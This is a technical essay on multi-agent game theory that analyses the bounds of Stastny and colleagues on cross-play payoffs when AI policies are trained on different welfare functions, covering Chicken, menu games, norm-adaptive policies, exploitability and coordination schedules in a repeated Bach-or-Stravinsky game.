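In the conceding pairing, player 1 has the egalitarian policy and player 2 has the utilitarian one. Both yield, for payoffs of (5, 2.5). Both payoffs exceed the bound, even though both self-play profiles are equilibria. Player 1 would gain if play moved from the egalitarian equilibrium to mutual yielding, but it is already yielding and can't cause that move. Player 2 would have to stop daring, which would lower its own payoff by 1.5. The payoffs from mutual yielding are within the weaker limit for this pairing, which is (7, 4).

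The example also satisfies an assumption that Stastny and colleagues make before deriving their bound, which is that cross-play is Pareto-dominated. An even mix of the two equilibria pays (5.5, 3), which is better for both players than the (5, 2.5) from mutual yielding. Even in a single game with no shared coin, the players could improve on mutual yielding if each independently dared with a probability of one in ten. They would expect about (5.04, 2.57), because they would rarely both dare.

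This is the payoff structure of Chicken, where each player prefers, from best to worst, daring alone, both yielding, yielding alone, and both daring. Any such game breaks the unconditional bound if each welfare function selects a different one of the two equilibria, because a player's less favourable equilibrium is the one in which it yields alone, and it gets a higher payoff when both yield.

A small change to the payoffs shows that the assumption about dominated cross-play also matters. If mutual yielding gave (5, 3.5) instead of (5, 2.5), the two equilibria would survive, and the welfare functions would still select them, since mutual yielding would have a sum of 8.5 and a minimum of 3.5. But no mix of the other outcomes would be as good as mutual yielding for both players, so two conceding policies would reach a Pareto-efficient outcome. That outcome would also have the highest Nash product,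 5 × 3.5 = 17.5, though neither designer was aiming for it. Two insisting policies would still get nothing.

Mutual yielding is not stable, however, because with the changed payoffs player 1 could gain 2 by daring and player 2 could gain 0.5. Principals who expected a yielding partner would therefore be tempted to train a policy that dares.

### What the bound allows in the running game

The missing condition is hard to notice in the running example, because a mismatch gives both players 0 whichever of them is at which concert. Stastny and colleagues noted something similar in their March 2021 draft when they paired policies trained to maximise the sum of payoffs with policies trained to maximise that sum minus a penalty for inequality. Both players averaged 0.00, whichever of them followed which function. In a more complex game that they studied later, swapping the two functions between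 the players changes the scores greatly.

The table compares the bound with the payoffs in three insisting pairings of fixed policies, which do not react to the partner. The Nash policy alternates between the concerts, starting with Bach.

| Player 1 follows | Player 2 follows | Upper bound | Payoffs of fixed policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Egalitarian | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Utilitarian | Nash | 3, 1 | 2, 0.5 |
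| Nash | Egalitarian | 2, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The bound is higher when the two principals disagree less. Suppose player 1's welfare function selects Bach in a share λ of the rounds, and player 2's function selects it in a smaller share μ. The two self-play profiles then pay (2 + 2λ, 2 − λ) and (2 + 2μ, 2 − μ), so the bound is

(2 + 2μ, 2 − λ).

If the two schedules overlap as much as possible, the players are together at Bach in a share μ of the rounds and together at Stravinsky in a share 1 − λ. In the remaining share, λ − μ, they are apart. Their payoffs are

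(2 + 4μ − 2λ, 2 + μ − 2λ).

Compared with its preferred deal, player 1 loses 4(λ − μ) and player 2 loses 2(λ − μ). These losses are proportional to the disagreement, and the equilibrium conditions account for only half of them, since at the bound the players would lose exactly half as much. With the permanent triggers behind Proposition 1, by contrast, even a slight disagreement can reduce payoffs as much as a large one.

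The bound of (2, 1) for the utilitarian and egalitarian functions equals the limit in Proposition 1 only by coincidence. The limit comes from the minimax values, whereas the bound comes from the payoffs in self-play. The bound therefore stays at (2, 1) when players can refuse to play, even though that option lowers the minimax values to (0, 0).

Even in the running game, two conceding policies can exceed the bound if they react to a mismatch. Suppose player 1 has an egalitarian policy that chooses S until its partner chooses B, then alternates between B and S, starting with B. Player 2 has a utilitarian policy that chooses B until its partner chooses S, then alternates in the same way. Each policy can belong to an equilibrium that maximises its own welfare function. Neither player has a reason to set off the alternation, since player 2 would average 1.5 per round instead of the 2 it gets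 in the egalitarian profile, and player 1 would average 3 instead of the 4 it gets in the utilitarian profile. When the two policies meet, however, they mismatch once and then alternate, for average payoffs of about (3, 1.5). This is well above the bound of (2, 1), though the lost round leaves the result just short of Pareto optimality.

### In what sense cross-play is dominated

Having derived their bound, Stastny and colleagues conclude that the cross-play profile "must be strictly dominated". In the insisting pairing this follows without the assumption that cross-play is dominated, as long as the two self-play profiles are Pareto-optimal equilibria with different payoffs. Write the payoffs of π^w as (a₁, a₂), those of π^w′ as (b₁, b₂), and those of cross-play as (c₁, c₂). Player 1 prefers π^w and player 2 prefers π^w′, so a₁ > b₁ and b₂ > a₂. The two equilibrium inequalities are c₁ ≤ b₁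 and c₂ ≤ a₂. Putting these together gives

c₁ ≤ b₁ < a₁ and c₂ ≤ a₂ < b₂.

Neither player does better in cross-play than in either self-play profile. Player 1 does strictly worse than in π^w, and player 2 does strictly worse than in π^w′. Each self-play profile therefore dominates cross-play, but the improvement may be strict only for the player who prefers that profile. In the running game, a cross-play payoff exactly at the bound of (2, 1) would give player 2 as much as joint Bach does and player 1 as much as joint Stravinsky does.

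The players need to mix the two profiles to get an outcome that is strictly better for both. Any mix that puts some weight on each profile gives player 1 more than b₁ and player 2 more than a₂, so both do better than in cross-play. In the running game, taking turns gives (3, 1.5), which improves on (2, 1) for both players.

Stastny and colleagues instead argue by contradiction. If cross-play were not dominated, one player would have to get the same value from both self-play profiles. The other player would do worse in one of the profiles, so that profile would not be Pareto-optimal. This argument also works, but only because the bound already limits each player to the smaller of their own two values, so it too needs the insisting pairing.

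In the conceding pairing of the bridge game, both players yield and get (5, 2.5). Neither self-play profile dominates this outcome, because player 2 gets only 2 in the utilitarian profile and player 1 gets only 4 in the egalitarian one. A mix of the two profiles does improve on it for both players, but if mutual yielding gave (5, 3.5), no mix would. The assumption that cross-play is dominated is therefore needed for conceding policies but not for insisting ones.

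When both principals insist on their own welfare functions, either one would therefore have done at least as well by adopting the other's and training a policy to match, and the other principal would have done strictly better. But if both give way, they end up in the conceding pairing, which may be better or just as bad.

### Policies that are only nearly in equilibrium

Training seldom produces an exact equilibrium. Suppose that no player could gain more than a small amount ε by deviating from either profile. The same two steps then give

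V₁(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≤ V₁(π^w′) + ε and V₂(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≤ V₂(π^w) + ε.

Small training errors therefore loosen the bound only slightly. With ε = 0.1 per round, insisting policies in the running game could get at most (2.1, 1.1). However, policies from two training runs that ended far from equilibrium could do better together than either does alone.

In the negotiation game of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), mixed pairs of language models often did better than pairs of the same model. When the two sides' goals conflicted strongly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini reached a joint efficiency of 79.8 per cent, compared with 63.7 and 68.2 per cent in self-play. Two insisting policies from welfare-maximising equilibria could not have improved on both self-play results, because each self-play profile would have dominated their cross-play outcome. But these are general-purpose models, and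 there is no reason to suppose that their self-play was an equilibrium of this game, let alone one that maximised a welfare function, so the bound need not apply to them.

### Why zero-sum games are different

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so V₂ = −V₁. An upper limit on player 2's payoff is then a lower limit on player 1's. The inequality V₂(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≤ V₂(π^w) becomes V₁(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≥ V₁(π^w), and together with player 1's own inequality it gives

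V₁(π^w) ≤ V₁(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≤ V₁(π^w′).

Welfare functions have little to do in such a game, since the sum of the payoffs is always zero, so here w and w′ are merely labels for two equilibria. The labels can be exchanged. Pairing player 1's policy from π^w′ with player 2's policy from π^w gives

V₁(π^w′) ≤ V₁(π₁^w′, π₂^w) ≤ V₁(π^w).

The first line implies that V₁(π^w) is no larger than V₁(π^w′), and the second implies that it is no smaller, so all four values are equal. In both cross-play profiles, each player already gets the most it can against its partner's policy, so both profiles are equilibria. Each player can therefore take its policy from any equilibrium without knowing which one its opponent chose.

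*Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (Murhekar and Sharma, 2023) proves the result by the same comparison of deviations. It studies games that continue until both players pick the same action, such as hand cricket, a children's game from India in which the batter keeps scoring until the bowler shows the same number. Strategies in these games can depend on the whole history of play, so there are uncountably many even without randomisation. The proof still works because it compares only four pairs of strategies and then considers arbitrary deviations from them. The set of policies in a repeated bargaining game is equally large.

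Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called this property the interchangeability condition. A game satisfies it if replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from any other equilibrium still gives an equilibrium. Nash called such a game "solvable" and defined its solution as the set of all its equilibria. He noted that two-person zero-sum games are always solvable.

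The equilibria of the running game are not interchangeable. Replacing player 2's policy in the always-Bach equilibrium with its policy from the always-Stravinsky equilibrium leaves the players at different concerts, where either would gain by switching. Nash gives a very similar example, with equilibrium payoffs of (1, 2) and (2, 1), and marks it as unsolvable. He adds that empirical tests show a tendency toward the first equilibrium, so people may coordinate even where the theory gives them no solution. Another of his unsolvable games has two equilibria with payoffs of (1, 1), while any mismatch gives each player −10. The players in that game have identical interests, so equilibria can fail to be interchangeable even without conflict. Conflict makes the failure harder to repair, because players with identical interests could happily adopt each other's choice.

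In the lecture notes *Zero Sum Games*, Rubinstein (2005) explains the result from the standpoint of a cautious player. A maxminimizer is an action that maximizes a player's worst-case payoff. In a zero-sum game that has an equilibrium, two actions form an equilibrium exactly when both are maxminimizers. A player can therefore find its half of an equilibrium by considering only its own worst case.

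Equilibrium limits how much insisting policies can earn together, but it does not guarantee them a minimum. In the running game, player 1 can guarantee itself an average of 1.33 by choosing Bach with probability 1/3, because its expected payoff is then the same whichever concert player 2 chooses. Player 2 can guarantee itself 0.67 by choosing Bach with probability 2/3. These cautious policies do not form an equilibrium, since player 1 would do better against player 2's policy by always choosing Bach. Yet they earn (1.33, 0.67) together, while the always-Bach and always-Stravinsky policies, each taken from an equilibrium, earn (0, 0).

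Researchers who train systems for zero-sum games can rely on interchangeability. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) uses it for pursuit-evasion games, in which a team of pursuers tries to catch an evader, and notes that finding one equilibrium policy for each side is enough. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) points out that the term "equilibrium" normally applies only to a whole collection of strategies, one for each player. In a bargaining problem, a company that describes its system as playing an equilibrium policy gives an incomplete description unless it also specifies the partner policy with which that policy forms an equilibrium.

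Some games that are not zero-sum are also interchangeable. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) examines games in which a defender with limited resources protects some targets and an attacker chooses one to strike. The two sides may value the targets differently, so their interests need not be exactly opposed. But every equilibrium corresponds to an equilibrium of a related zero-sum game, with the attacker's probabilities rescaled, so policies from different equilibria can still be swapped.

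Payoffs can change after a swap in these games. In one example, the defender's only equilibrium strategy is to always guard the first of two targets, which leaves the attacker indifferent between them. The defender gets 1 if the attacker always strikes the guarded target, but only 2/3 if the attacker strikes it two times in three. Both are equilibria. The defender can't improve on the worse one by changing its own policy, but it also can't have prepared for the wrong equilibrium, because its strategy is the same in both.

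## Flexible policies and how partners exploit them

In a bargaining problem, a designer cannot pick a policy from any equilibrium and expect it to work well with the partner's policy. One remedy is a policy that can follow more than one norm. In the running example, player 1 could start at Bach and move to Stravinsky if player 2 refuses to come. This policy rarely leaves the players at different concerts for long, but a partner who knows about it has no reason to go to Bach. Whether that makes the policy exploitable depends on the definition of exploitability.

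### Three uses of "exploitable"

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same average payoff in every equilibrium. If v₂* is this value for player 2, the exploitability of player 1's policy is

ε₁(π₁) = max over π₂′ of V₂(π₁, π₂′) − v₂*,

according to *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023). This is how much more than its value player 2 can get by responding as well as possible, and player 1 loses the same amount. In rock-paper-scissors, where the value is 0, a player who always chooses rock can lose 1 per round, while one who chooses at random loses nothing on average. *Student of Games* (2021) describes an equilibrium policy in such games as "perfect defence", but adds that the guarantee means less in other games.

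Other researchers apply the word to a whole profile. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for research on learning in games, defines player i's incentive to deviate as

δ_i(π) = max over π_i′ of V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π).

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages this quantity over the players and calls the result exploitability. It is zero exactly when the profile is an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game it equals the average of the two policies' separate exploitabilities, so the two definitions agree.

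In a bargaining problem, a high exploitability score can reflect the players' chances to gain by giving way. Always-B paired with always-S has an exploitability of 1.5, the average of the players' possible gains of 2 and 1. But each player can collect its gain only by joining the other at the other's favourite concert, which hardly counts as exploiting anyone.

A low exploitability score can also mislead. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), which studies a multiplayer board game, warns that agents can have low exploitability without playing well. For example, they might all make pre-specified moves and unite against anyone who deviates. In the running game, the wasteful arrangement in which threats enforce deliberate mismatches has zero exploitability.

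Stastny and colleagues call a policy exploitable when it is not in equilibrium, so that a partner can gain by leaving the profile for which the designer built it. In a bargaining problem, the partner typically gains by insisting on a different norm. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, which has to be stated because a player's payoff differs between equilibria. If player 1 gives in and player 2 gets 2, player 2 gains 1 compared with joint Bach, 0.5 compared with the even mix, and nothing compared with joint Stravinsky.

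### Policies that follow more than one norm

The formal definition of a norm-adaptive policy starts with a set 𝒩 of at least two norms and a function N_i that assigns one of them to every history player i might observe. The function must select each norm in the set after at least one history. A policy π_i′ is norm-adaptive if, for every history h, there is a policy π_i that is compatible with the norm N_i(h) and satisfies

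π_i′(h) = π_i(h).

In other words, the history determines which norm applies, and the player then acts as that norm allows, which may include punishing the partner.

This definition is broader than the name suggests. If the two norms are always choosing B and always choosing S, a player who alternates between the concerts regardless of what the partner does is norm-adaptive. Flexibility helps resolve disagreements only if N_i depends on the partner's actions.

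Stastny and colleagues also describe higher-order norms, and the policies that comply with them are themselves norm-adaptive. Such norms could include tossing a coin to choose between the two players' principles, or following each principle in turn. Players can disagree about these norms too, so flexibility may only move the disagreement to a higher level.

The flexible algorithm amTFT(𝒲) starts by following one welfare function from a set 𝒲. If the partner seems to be following a different one, the algorithm draws again from 𝒲. It punishes only if it detects actual defection. Because it checks for disagreement first, a partner with a different idea of fairness does not trigger the punishments that can trap inflexible policies.

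A simplified version shows why this prevents breakdown. Suppose both players in the running game accept the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, notice a mismatch after one round, and then each draw again with equal probabilities. They have an even chance of matching in each round, so on average they waste one round before they meet. They then stay at that concert, which is equally likely to be Bach or Stravinsky. Patient players can therefore expect payoffs of about (3, 1.5), whereas inflexible players might get nothing.

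Now suppose that player 2 accepts only the egalitarian function and always chooses Stravinsky (S). Player 1 keeps drawing until it also chooses S, which again wastes one round on average, and both then get 2 per round. Because player 1 stops drawing only when their choices match, player 2 gets its favourite outcome by always choosing S.

This is milder than exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator whose partner defects does worse than under mutual defection. The flexible player here gets 2, which is better than both breakdown and the 1.33 it could guarantee itself by playing cautiously. It loses only compared with the even mix that two flexible players would have reached.

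Adapting to a partner can make an agent exploitable in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to identify its partner's strategy and adapt to it during play. A new agent trained against this one learned to extort it. When two extortionate agents trained together, they pushed each other towards cooperation. In a bargaining problem, such pressure could favour any of several cooperative outcomes.

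### The menu game

In their March 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues model the choice between flexibility and insistence as a small game. Each player trains a policy for every welfare function it is willing to follow, and both then announce their sets of functions, or menus, at the same time. If the menus overlap, a uniform random draw selects one function from the overlap, and both players use the policies they trained for it. Otherwise, each player uses a default policy.

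The draft's example has two welfare functions. The utilitarian sum, U, selects joint Bach. The inequity-averse function, IA, subtracts a penalty for inequality from that sum and selects joint Stravinsky. Player 1's default policy follows U and player 2's follows IA, so without an overlap they go to different concerts and get nothing.

| | Player 2 announces {U} | Player 2 announces {IA} | Player 2 announces {U, IA} |
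|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 announces {U} | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 announces {IA} | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 announces {U, IA} | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

For player 1, announcing {U, IA} weakly dominates announcing {IA}. If player 2 announces {IA}, both menus give player 1 a payoff of 2. If player 2 announces {U}, player 1 gets 4 from {U, IA} and 0 from {IA}, and if player 2 announces both functions, player 1 gets 3 and 2 respectively. By the same reasoning, {U} is weakly dominated for player 2, so neither player has a reason to leave its favourite function off the menu.

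| | Player 2 insists on {IA} | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists on {U} | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

When the players choose how flexible to be, they are playing Chicken, where insisting is daring and being flexible is yielding. The original game, Bach or Stravinsky, is not Chicken, because neither player gains by leaving a concert that the other is attending.

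Stastny and colleagues (2021) state that accepting a set of welfare functions instead of just one brings about a weak Pareto improvement. In the menu game, this is true against a partner who accepts only one function. But if player 2 accepts both, player 1's switch from {U} to {U, IA} changes the payoffs from (4, 1) to (3, 1.5), which leaves player 1 worse off.

According to the draft, players do not announce both functions in equilibrium because doing so is exploitable. This is right if it means that they cannot both do so with certainty, since either would gain by insisting on one function. But the small game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each, one player insists while the other accepts both. A flexible menu is therefore the best reply to an insisting partner, and the difficulty is deciding which player should be flexible.

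### When flexibility pays

The game also has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2, respectively, insist. Player 1 expects 4(1 − q) from insisting and 3(1 − q) + 2q from accepting both, which are equal when q = 1/3. Player 2 expects 2(1 − p) from insisting and 1.5(1 − p) + p from accepting both, which are equal when p = 1/3.

In this equilibrium each player insists one time in three, and they collide one time in nine. Their expected payoffs are (8/3, 4/3), compared with (3, 1.5) if both were always flexible. Each loses one ninth of that payoff because the gains from insisting successfully cancel out the losses from giving way, so only the collisions reduce their payoffs. The result is the same if no designer randomizes but a third of the principals in each role insist and nobody knows in advance which kind of partner they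 will meet.

For player 1, insisting gains 1 against a flexible partner and loses 2 against an insisting one, so flexibility is better only if the partner insists with a probability above 1/3. Both amounts are half as large for player 2, so the threshold is the same.

If a player gets a from its own norm, b from its partner's and 0 from a collision, and the draw is even, it should be flexible only if its partner insists with probability greater than (a − b)/(a + b). For a player who gets 9 from its own norm and 1 from its partner's, this threshold is 80 per cent. Principals who offer their partners a poor deal therefore make those partners more willing to risk a collision.

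Dutta finds a related effect in his model of costly concessions. For some pairs of incompatible demands, either player could be the one to back down in equilibrium, much as in Chicken. But a more extreme demand leaves the other player less to gain by conceding, so that player is more likely to hold out. Dutta also shows that nobody actually backs down in equilibrium, because a player who expected to would avoid the cost by making a compatible demand at the start.

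### Seeing the other side's commitment

The order of announcements also matters. If player 1 can publicly announce {U} before player 2 chooses a menu, player 2 does best to include U, and player 1 gets 4. This is Schelling's paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He adds that such a commitment needlessly gives up flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it.

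Schelling observes that when neither side can see the other's choice, as with letters that cross in the post, each has to consider how likely the other is to have already committed. In the menu game, insisting is worthwhile only while that likelihood is below 1/3. Schelling also notes that a party known to be unable to receive messages may have the advantage, because nobody can talk that party out of a commitment.

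In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested simultaneous commitments in the laboratory. A proposer and a responder had to divide 12 euros, and both could first commit to a minimum share. If the minimums added up to more than 12, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Many pairs of minimums form equilibria, but a proposer who is unsure what the responder will do loses nothing by staying uncommitted and claiming whatever is left. A selfish responder should then demand 10. Instead, most players on both sides committed to about half, and in late rounds almost no money was lost.

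The players did better than in a version without advance commitments, where rejected offers remained costly even in late rounds. So being able to commit in advance does not always lead to collisions. But these players had an obvious compromise of six euros each, and the running game has no equally obvious one.

### Why pure coordination is easier

Stastny and colleagues apply the same protocol to a game in which both players get 1 if they choose the same action, A or B, and 0 otherwise. Each player announces which actions they are willing to take. A player who announces both always gets 1, because the two announcements must overlap. A player who announces only A gets 1 if the partner accepts A and 0 if the partner accepts only B. Announcing both is therefore weakly dominant, and no partner can benefit by exploiting it, because neither player cares which action they settle on.

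In the menu game, announcing both welfare functions also guarantees that the menus overlap. Player 1 may still prefer to announce only {U}, because it gets 4 from joint Bach and only 2 from joint Stravinsky.

### All-or-nothing offers and compromise norms

*Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) contains an earlier version of the menu game. Each agent announces the joint moves it would accept, and a fair arbiter selects a binding one from the overlap. If there is no overlap, each agent makes a separate move that it chose beforehand. Rosenschein and Genesereth prove that it is always rational to include one's own best outcome, as in the step that removed player 1's {IA} and player 2's {U}. They also note that an agent who expects the other to be accommodating does best to offer only its favourite outcome. If both agents reason this way, they reach no agreement.

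They suggest allowing an offer that combines several outcomes and that the other side has to match exactly. In the Battle of the Sexes, both agents could offer only an even chance of each concert. In the running game, this would give (3, 1.5), and neither player could gain by insisting on its favourite concert instead, because the offers would no longer match. But this protection comes from insisting on the even mix and refusing every other deal. A player who makes this offer gets nothing against a partner who accepts only Stravinsky, while a flexible player would get 2.

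Rosenschein and Genesereth combine such offers with the assumption that agents are similar bargainers, who accept any outcome that gives them at least a common minimum payoff. If this minimum is 1.5 in the running game, player 1 accepts either concert and player 2 accepts only Stravinsky, so they get (2, 2). If it is 1, both players accept either concert, and their expected payoffs are (3, 1.5). Player 1 would therefore prefer the lower minimum and player 2 the higher one. A common minimum also requires comparing the two players' payoffs, which Rosenschein and Genesereth acknowledge utility theory does not ordinarily allow.

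A compromise norm works better if both players can include it in their menus alongside their favourites. We can add the Nash function N, which selects the even mix, and let each player choose how far to extend its menu from its favourite towards its partner's.

| | Player 2 announces {IA} | Player 2 announces {N, IA} | Player 2 announces {U, N, IA} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 announces {U} | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
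| Player 1 announces {U, N} | 0, 0 | 3, 1.5 | 3.5, 1.25 |
| Player 1 announces {U, N, IA} | 2, 2 | 2.5, 1.75 | 3, 1.5 |

If player 1 announces {U, N} and player 2 announces {N, IA}, neither can gain by changing its menu. Player 1 would get 2.5 by adding IA and nothing by dropping N. Limited flexibility can therefore survive in equilibrium if both players know which compromise to expect. However, the two equilibria in which one side gives way completely remain, and a player who announces {U, N} still gets nothing against {IA}. Accepting IA as well would prevent this, but the policy would then no longer be part of the compromise equilibrium. This is an instance of a more general conflict between robustness and equilibrium.

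### Favouring one's own norm

A player could try to limit exploitation by accepting both norms but giving its own a better chance of being selected. In the menu game, suppose that the draw selects U with probability λ when both functions are in the overlap. Two flexible players then have expected payoffs of (2 + 2λ, 2 − λ). They could get the same payoffs by mixing the two concerts in the original game, so choosing λ is the original bargaining problem again, as Stastny and colleagues acknowledge.

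Weighting the draw towards one player also makes that player more willing to be flexible and the other less so. At λ = 3/4, two flexible players expect payoffs of (3.5, 1.25). Player 1 then does better by being flexible if player 2 insists more than 20 per cent of the time, but player 2 does better by being flexible only if player 1 insists more than about 43 per cent of the time.

In other games, choosing at random between two deals can be wasteful even when both deals are efficient. In the tariff negotiation, a tariff of t gives the Union 1 − t and the candidate the square root of t. A coin toss between tariffs of 0 and 1 gives each side 0.5 on average. A fixed tariff of 0.5 also gives the Union 0.5 but gives the candidate about 0.71.

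Players who draw norms separately, as in amTFT(𝒲), can each choose their own weights. Suppose they redraw only after a mismatch, and the discount factor is 0.96. Each player can draw evenly or favour its own norm nine times in ten. Their average payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Player 2 draws evenly | Player 2 favours IA |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 draws evenly | 2.88, 1.44 | 2.12, 1.83 |
| Player 1 favours U | 3.65, 1.06 | 2.54, 1.27 |

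Each player does better by favouring its own norm, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both do this than if neither does. With only these two options, the choice of weights is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who favour their own norms are still equally likely to end up at either concert, but they waste an average of about 4.6 rounds instead of one before they meet.

Against a partner that draws its own norm nine times in ten, a player does best by never drawing the partner's norm. This would give player 1 about 2.94, or player 2 about 1.47. If both players do this, they never settle on the same norm.

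### Guessing the partner's norm

When there are many possible welfare functions, weighting the draw towards the partner's likely one can save time. Suppose that a flexible player accepts ten welfare functions, the partner follows only one of them, and both get nothing in any round where their functions differ. Drawing evenly wastes nine rounds on average, so at a discount factor of 0.96 the players get about 74 per cent of what the partner's preferred deal is worth. If the flexible player instead gives the right function a probability of one half, they waste only one round on average and get about 96 per cent. Stastny and colleagues recommend favouring likely functions, but warn that a policy that guesses its partner's welfare function and accommodates it can be exploited by policies that do not. Better guesses make it easier for the partner to insist on its own function, because it loses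 fewer rounds before the flexible player accepts.

Accommodation can also fail when both players try it. If both guess correctly, they end up in the conceding pairing, each alone at the other's favourite concert. Drawing a norm at random eventually brings them together. But two players who each draw the other's norm nine times in ten waste as many rounds as two who favour their own, and also average (2.54, 1.27).

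## When more robustness takes a policy out of equilibrium

Even with better guesses and fairer draws, a partner still has a reason to insist on its own norm. According to Stastny and colleagues, a policy whose payoffs with partners who follow other norms exceed the bound on cross-play payoffs "will cease to be in equilibrium". Their brief argument is stronger in some respects and weaker in others than their wording suggests.

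### Why a compromise breaks the equilibrium

Suppose player 1's principal follows the welfare function w, and call player 1's policy π₁. Player 2 is a loyal partner if it uses π₂^w, its half of a Pareto-optimal profile π^w that maximises w.

1. π₁ and π₂^w form an equilibrium with payoffs V₁(π^w) and V₂(π^w).
2. Player 2 cannot gain by leaving an equilibrium alone, so V₂(π₁, π₂′) ≤ V₂(π^w) for every policy π₂′.
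3. Any Pareto-optimal outcome that gives player 1 less than V₁(π^w) gives player 2 more than V₂(π^w). Otherwise π^w would be better for player 1 at no cost to player 2, and the outcome would not be Pareto-optimal.
4. So if π₁ reaches such an outcome with any partner at all, the first premise is false.

The second premise covers every policy that player 2's principal could train, so it makes no difference whether a partner dissents out of conviction or for profit. Like the bound, the result still holds when the players can communicate. Stastny and colleagues note that this is true even of grounded messages, whose meaning is fixed in advance.

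In the running game, a loyal partner of a utilitarian player 1 gets 1 per round, and every Pareto-optimal outcome other than joint Bach gives player 2 more. Suppose π₁ always chooses Bach with a loyal partner but agrees to toss a coin with an egalitarian one. The egalitarian partner gets 1.5 per round, so player 2's principal would gain 0.5 per round by replacing a loyal policy with an egalitarian one.

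If the partner really is egalitarian, the coin toss gives player 1 a payoff of 3, more than the 2 that the bound allows. Player 1 loses only if the offer turns otherwise loyal partners into dissenters, which lowers its payoff from 4 to 3.

A policy can beat the bound and stay in equilibrium, although Stastny and colleagues say that "our policy" leaves equilibrium whenever it beats the bound. Only player 2's part of the bound depends on π₁ being in equilibrium, while player 1's part depends on the partner's policy. If an egalitarian player 2 concedes and plays Bach, player 1 gets 4 instead of at most 2. π₁ is still in equilibrium with π₂^w, but the egalitarian policy has become exploitable. The argument also does not apply to the conceding pairing, where two policies can beat the bound without giving anyone a reason to dissent.

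### The most an equilibrium policy can concede

A utilitarian policy can still concede something to an egalitarian partner, as long as dissent earns player 2 no more than 1. If the egalitarian policy is to remain in equilibrium too, player 1 can earn no more than 2. The players can reach both limits at once only by spending a third of the rounds together at Bach, a third together at Stravinsky and a third apart:

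(2, 1) = ⅓ (4, 1) + ⅓ (2, 2) + ⅓ (0, 0).

The players have to waste the last third deliberately, because the only efficient deal that limits player 2 to a payoff of 1 is for both to play Bach, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4. An egalitarian policy that accepted this deal would reward player 1's principal for abandoning the egalitarian norm.

Stastny and colleagues say that policies may be able to reach the bound if they have some way to coordinate, but they do not construct an example. Such policies are possible even without messages. Player 1 chooses B in round 1 and keeps choosing it as long as player 2 also chooses B. Player 2 starts with S and keeps choosing it as long as player 1 also chooses S. If their choices differ in round 1, each concludes that its counterpart follows the other norm, and they repeat a three-round schedule that counts round 1 as its first round.

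| Rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, … | B | S | 0, 0 |
| 2, 5, 8, … | B | B | 4, 1 |
| 3, 6, 9, … | S | S | 2, 2 |

If the partner ever leaves the schedule, player 1 chooses B for ever and player 2 chooses S for ever.

Recognition takes only one round here because only two norms are possible. With more norms, the players would need a longer opening or a way to exchange messages. They also need the same schedule. If player 2's policy scheduled Stravinsky for round 2 and player 1's scheduled Bach, each would treat the other as cheating, and they would never coordinate again. Principals who could not agree on a welfare function would therefore still have to agree on a schedule, though they have much less reason to disagree about that.

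The punishment is necessary because player 2 would otherwise skip the wasted rounds. By joining player 1 at Bach in rounds 4, 7 and so on, it could average about 1.33, which is more than a loyal partner gets. The order of the rounds also matters. If the schedule started with Stravinsky, player 2 could get 2 in that round, leave, and get 1 in every later round. With the wasted round first, a dissenter always takes its loss before any gain, so neither principal can profit from dissent at any discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.96, the two policies average about (1.97, 0.97), just below the bound.

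When patient players reach the bound, each gets as much as it can against its partner's policy. The cross-play profile is then an equilibrium, though a wasteful one. Both players would rather skip the wasted rounds, but those rounds keep either player from gaining by dissenting. Refusing some unfair deals at random would serve the same purpose.

### Closer norms waste less

The waste shrinks as the norms get closer. Suppose again that player 1's welfare function selects Bach in a share λ of the rounds and player 2's selects it in a smaller share μ, so the bound is (2 + 2μ, 2 − λ). If the players spend a share x of the rounds together at Bach and a share y together at Stravinsky, they reach the bound when

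4x + 2y = 2 + 2μ and x + 2y = 2 − λ.

The solution is x = (λ + 2μ)/3 and y = 1 − (2λ + μ)/3, so they are apart in a fraction (λ − μ)/3 of the rounds.

| Player 1 follows | Player 2 follows | Upper bound | Together at Bach | Together at Stravinsky | Apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Egalitarian | 2, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Utilitarian | Nash | 3, 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Nash | Egalitarian | 2, 1.5 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

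A Nash policy and an egalitarian one could thus repeat a six-round cycle in which both choose Bach once, both choose Stravinsky four times, and they choose differently once. Fixed policies choose differently at least three times as often, in a share λ − μ of the rounds.

A loyal partner also has less to gain from an efficient compromise when the two norms are closer. A compromise halfway between the Nash outcome of (3, 1.5) and the egalitarian outcome of (2, 2) gives player 2 a payoff of 1.75, which is 0.25 more than it would get as a loyal partner of the Nash policy. The gain is twice as large for a compromise halfway between the utilitarian and egalitarian outcomes.

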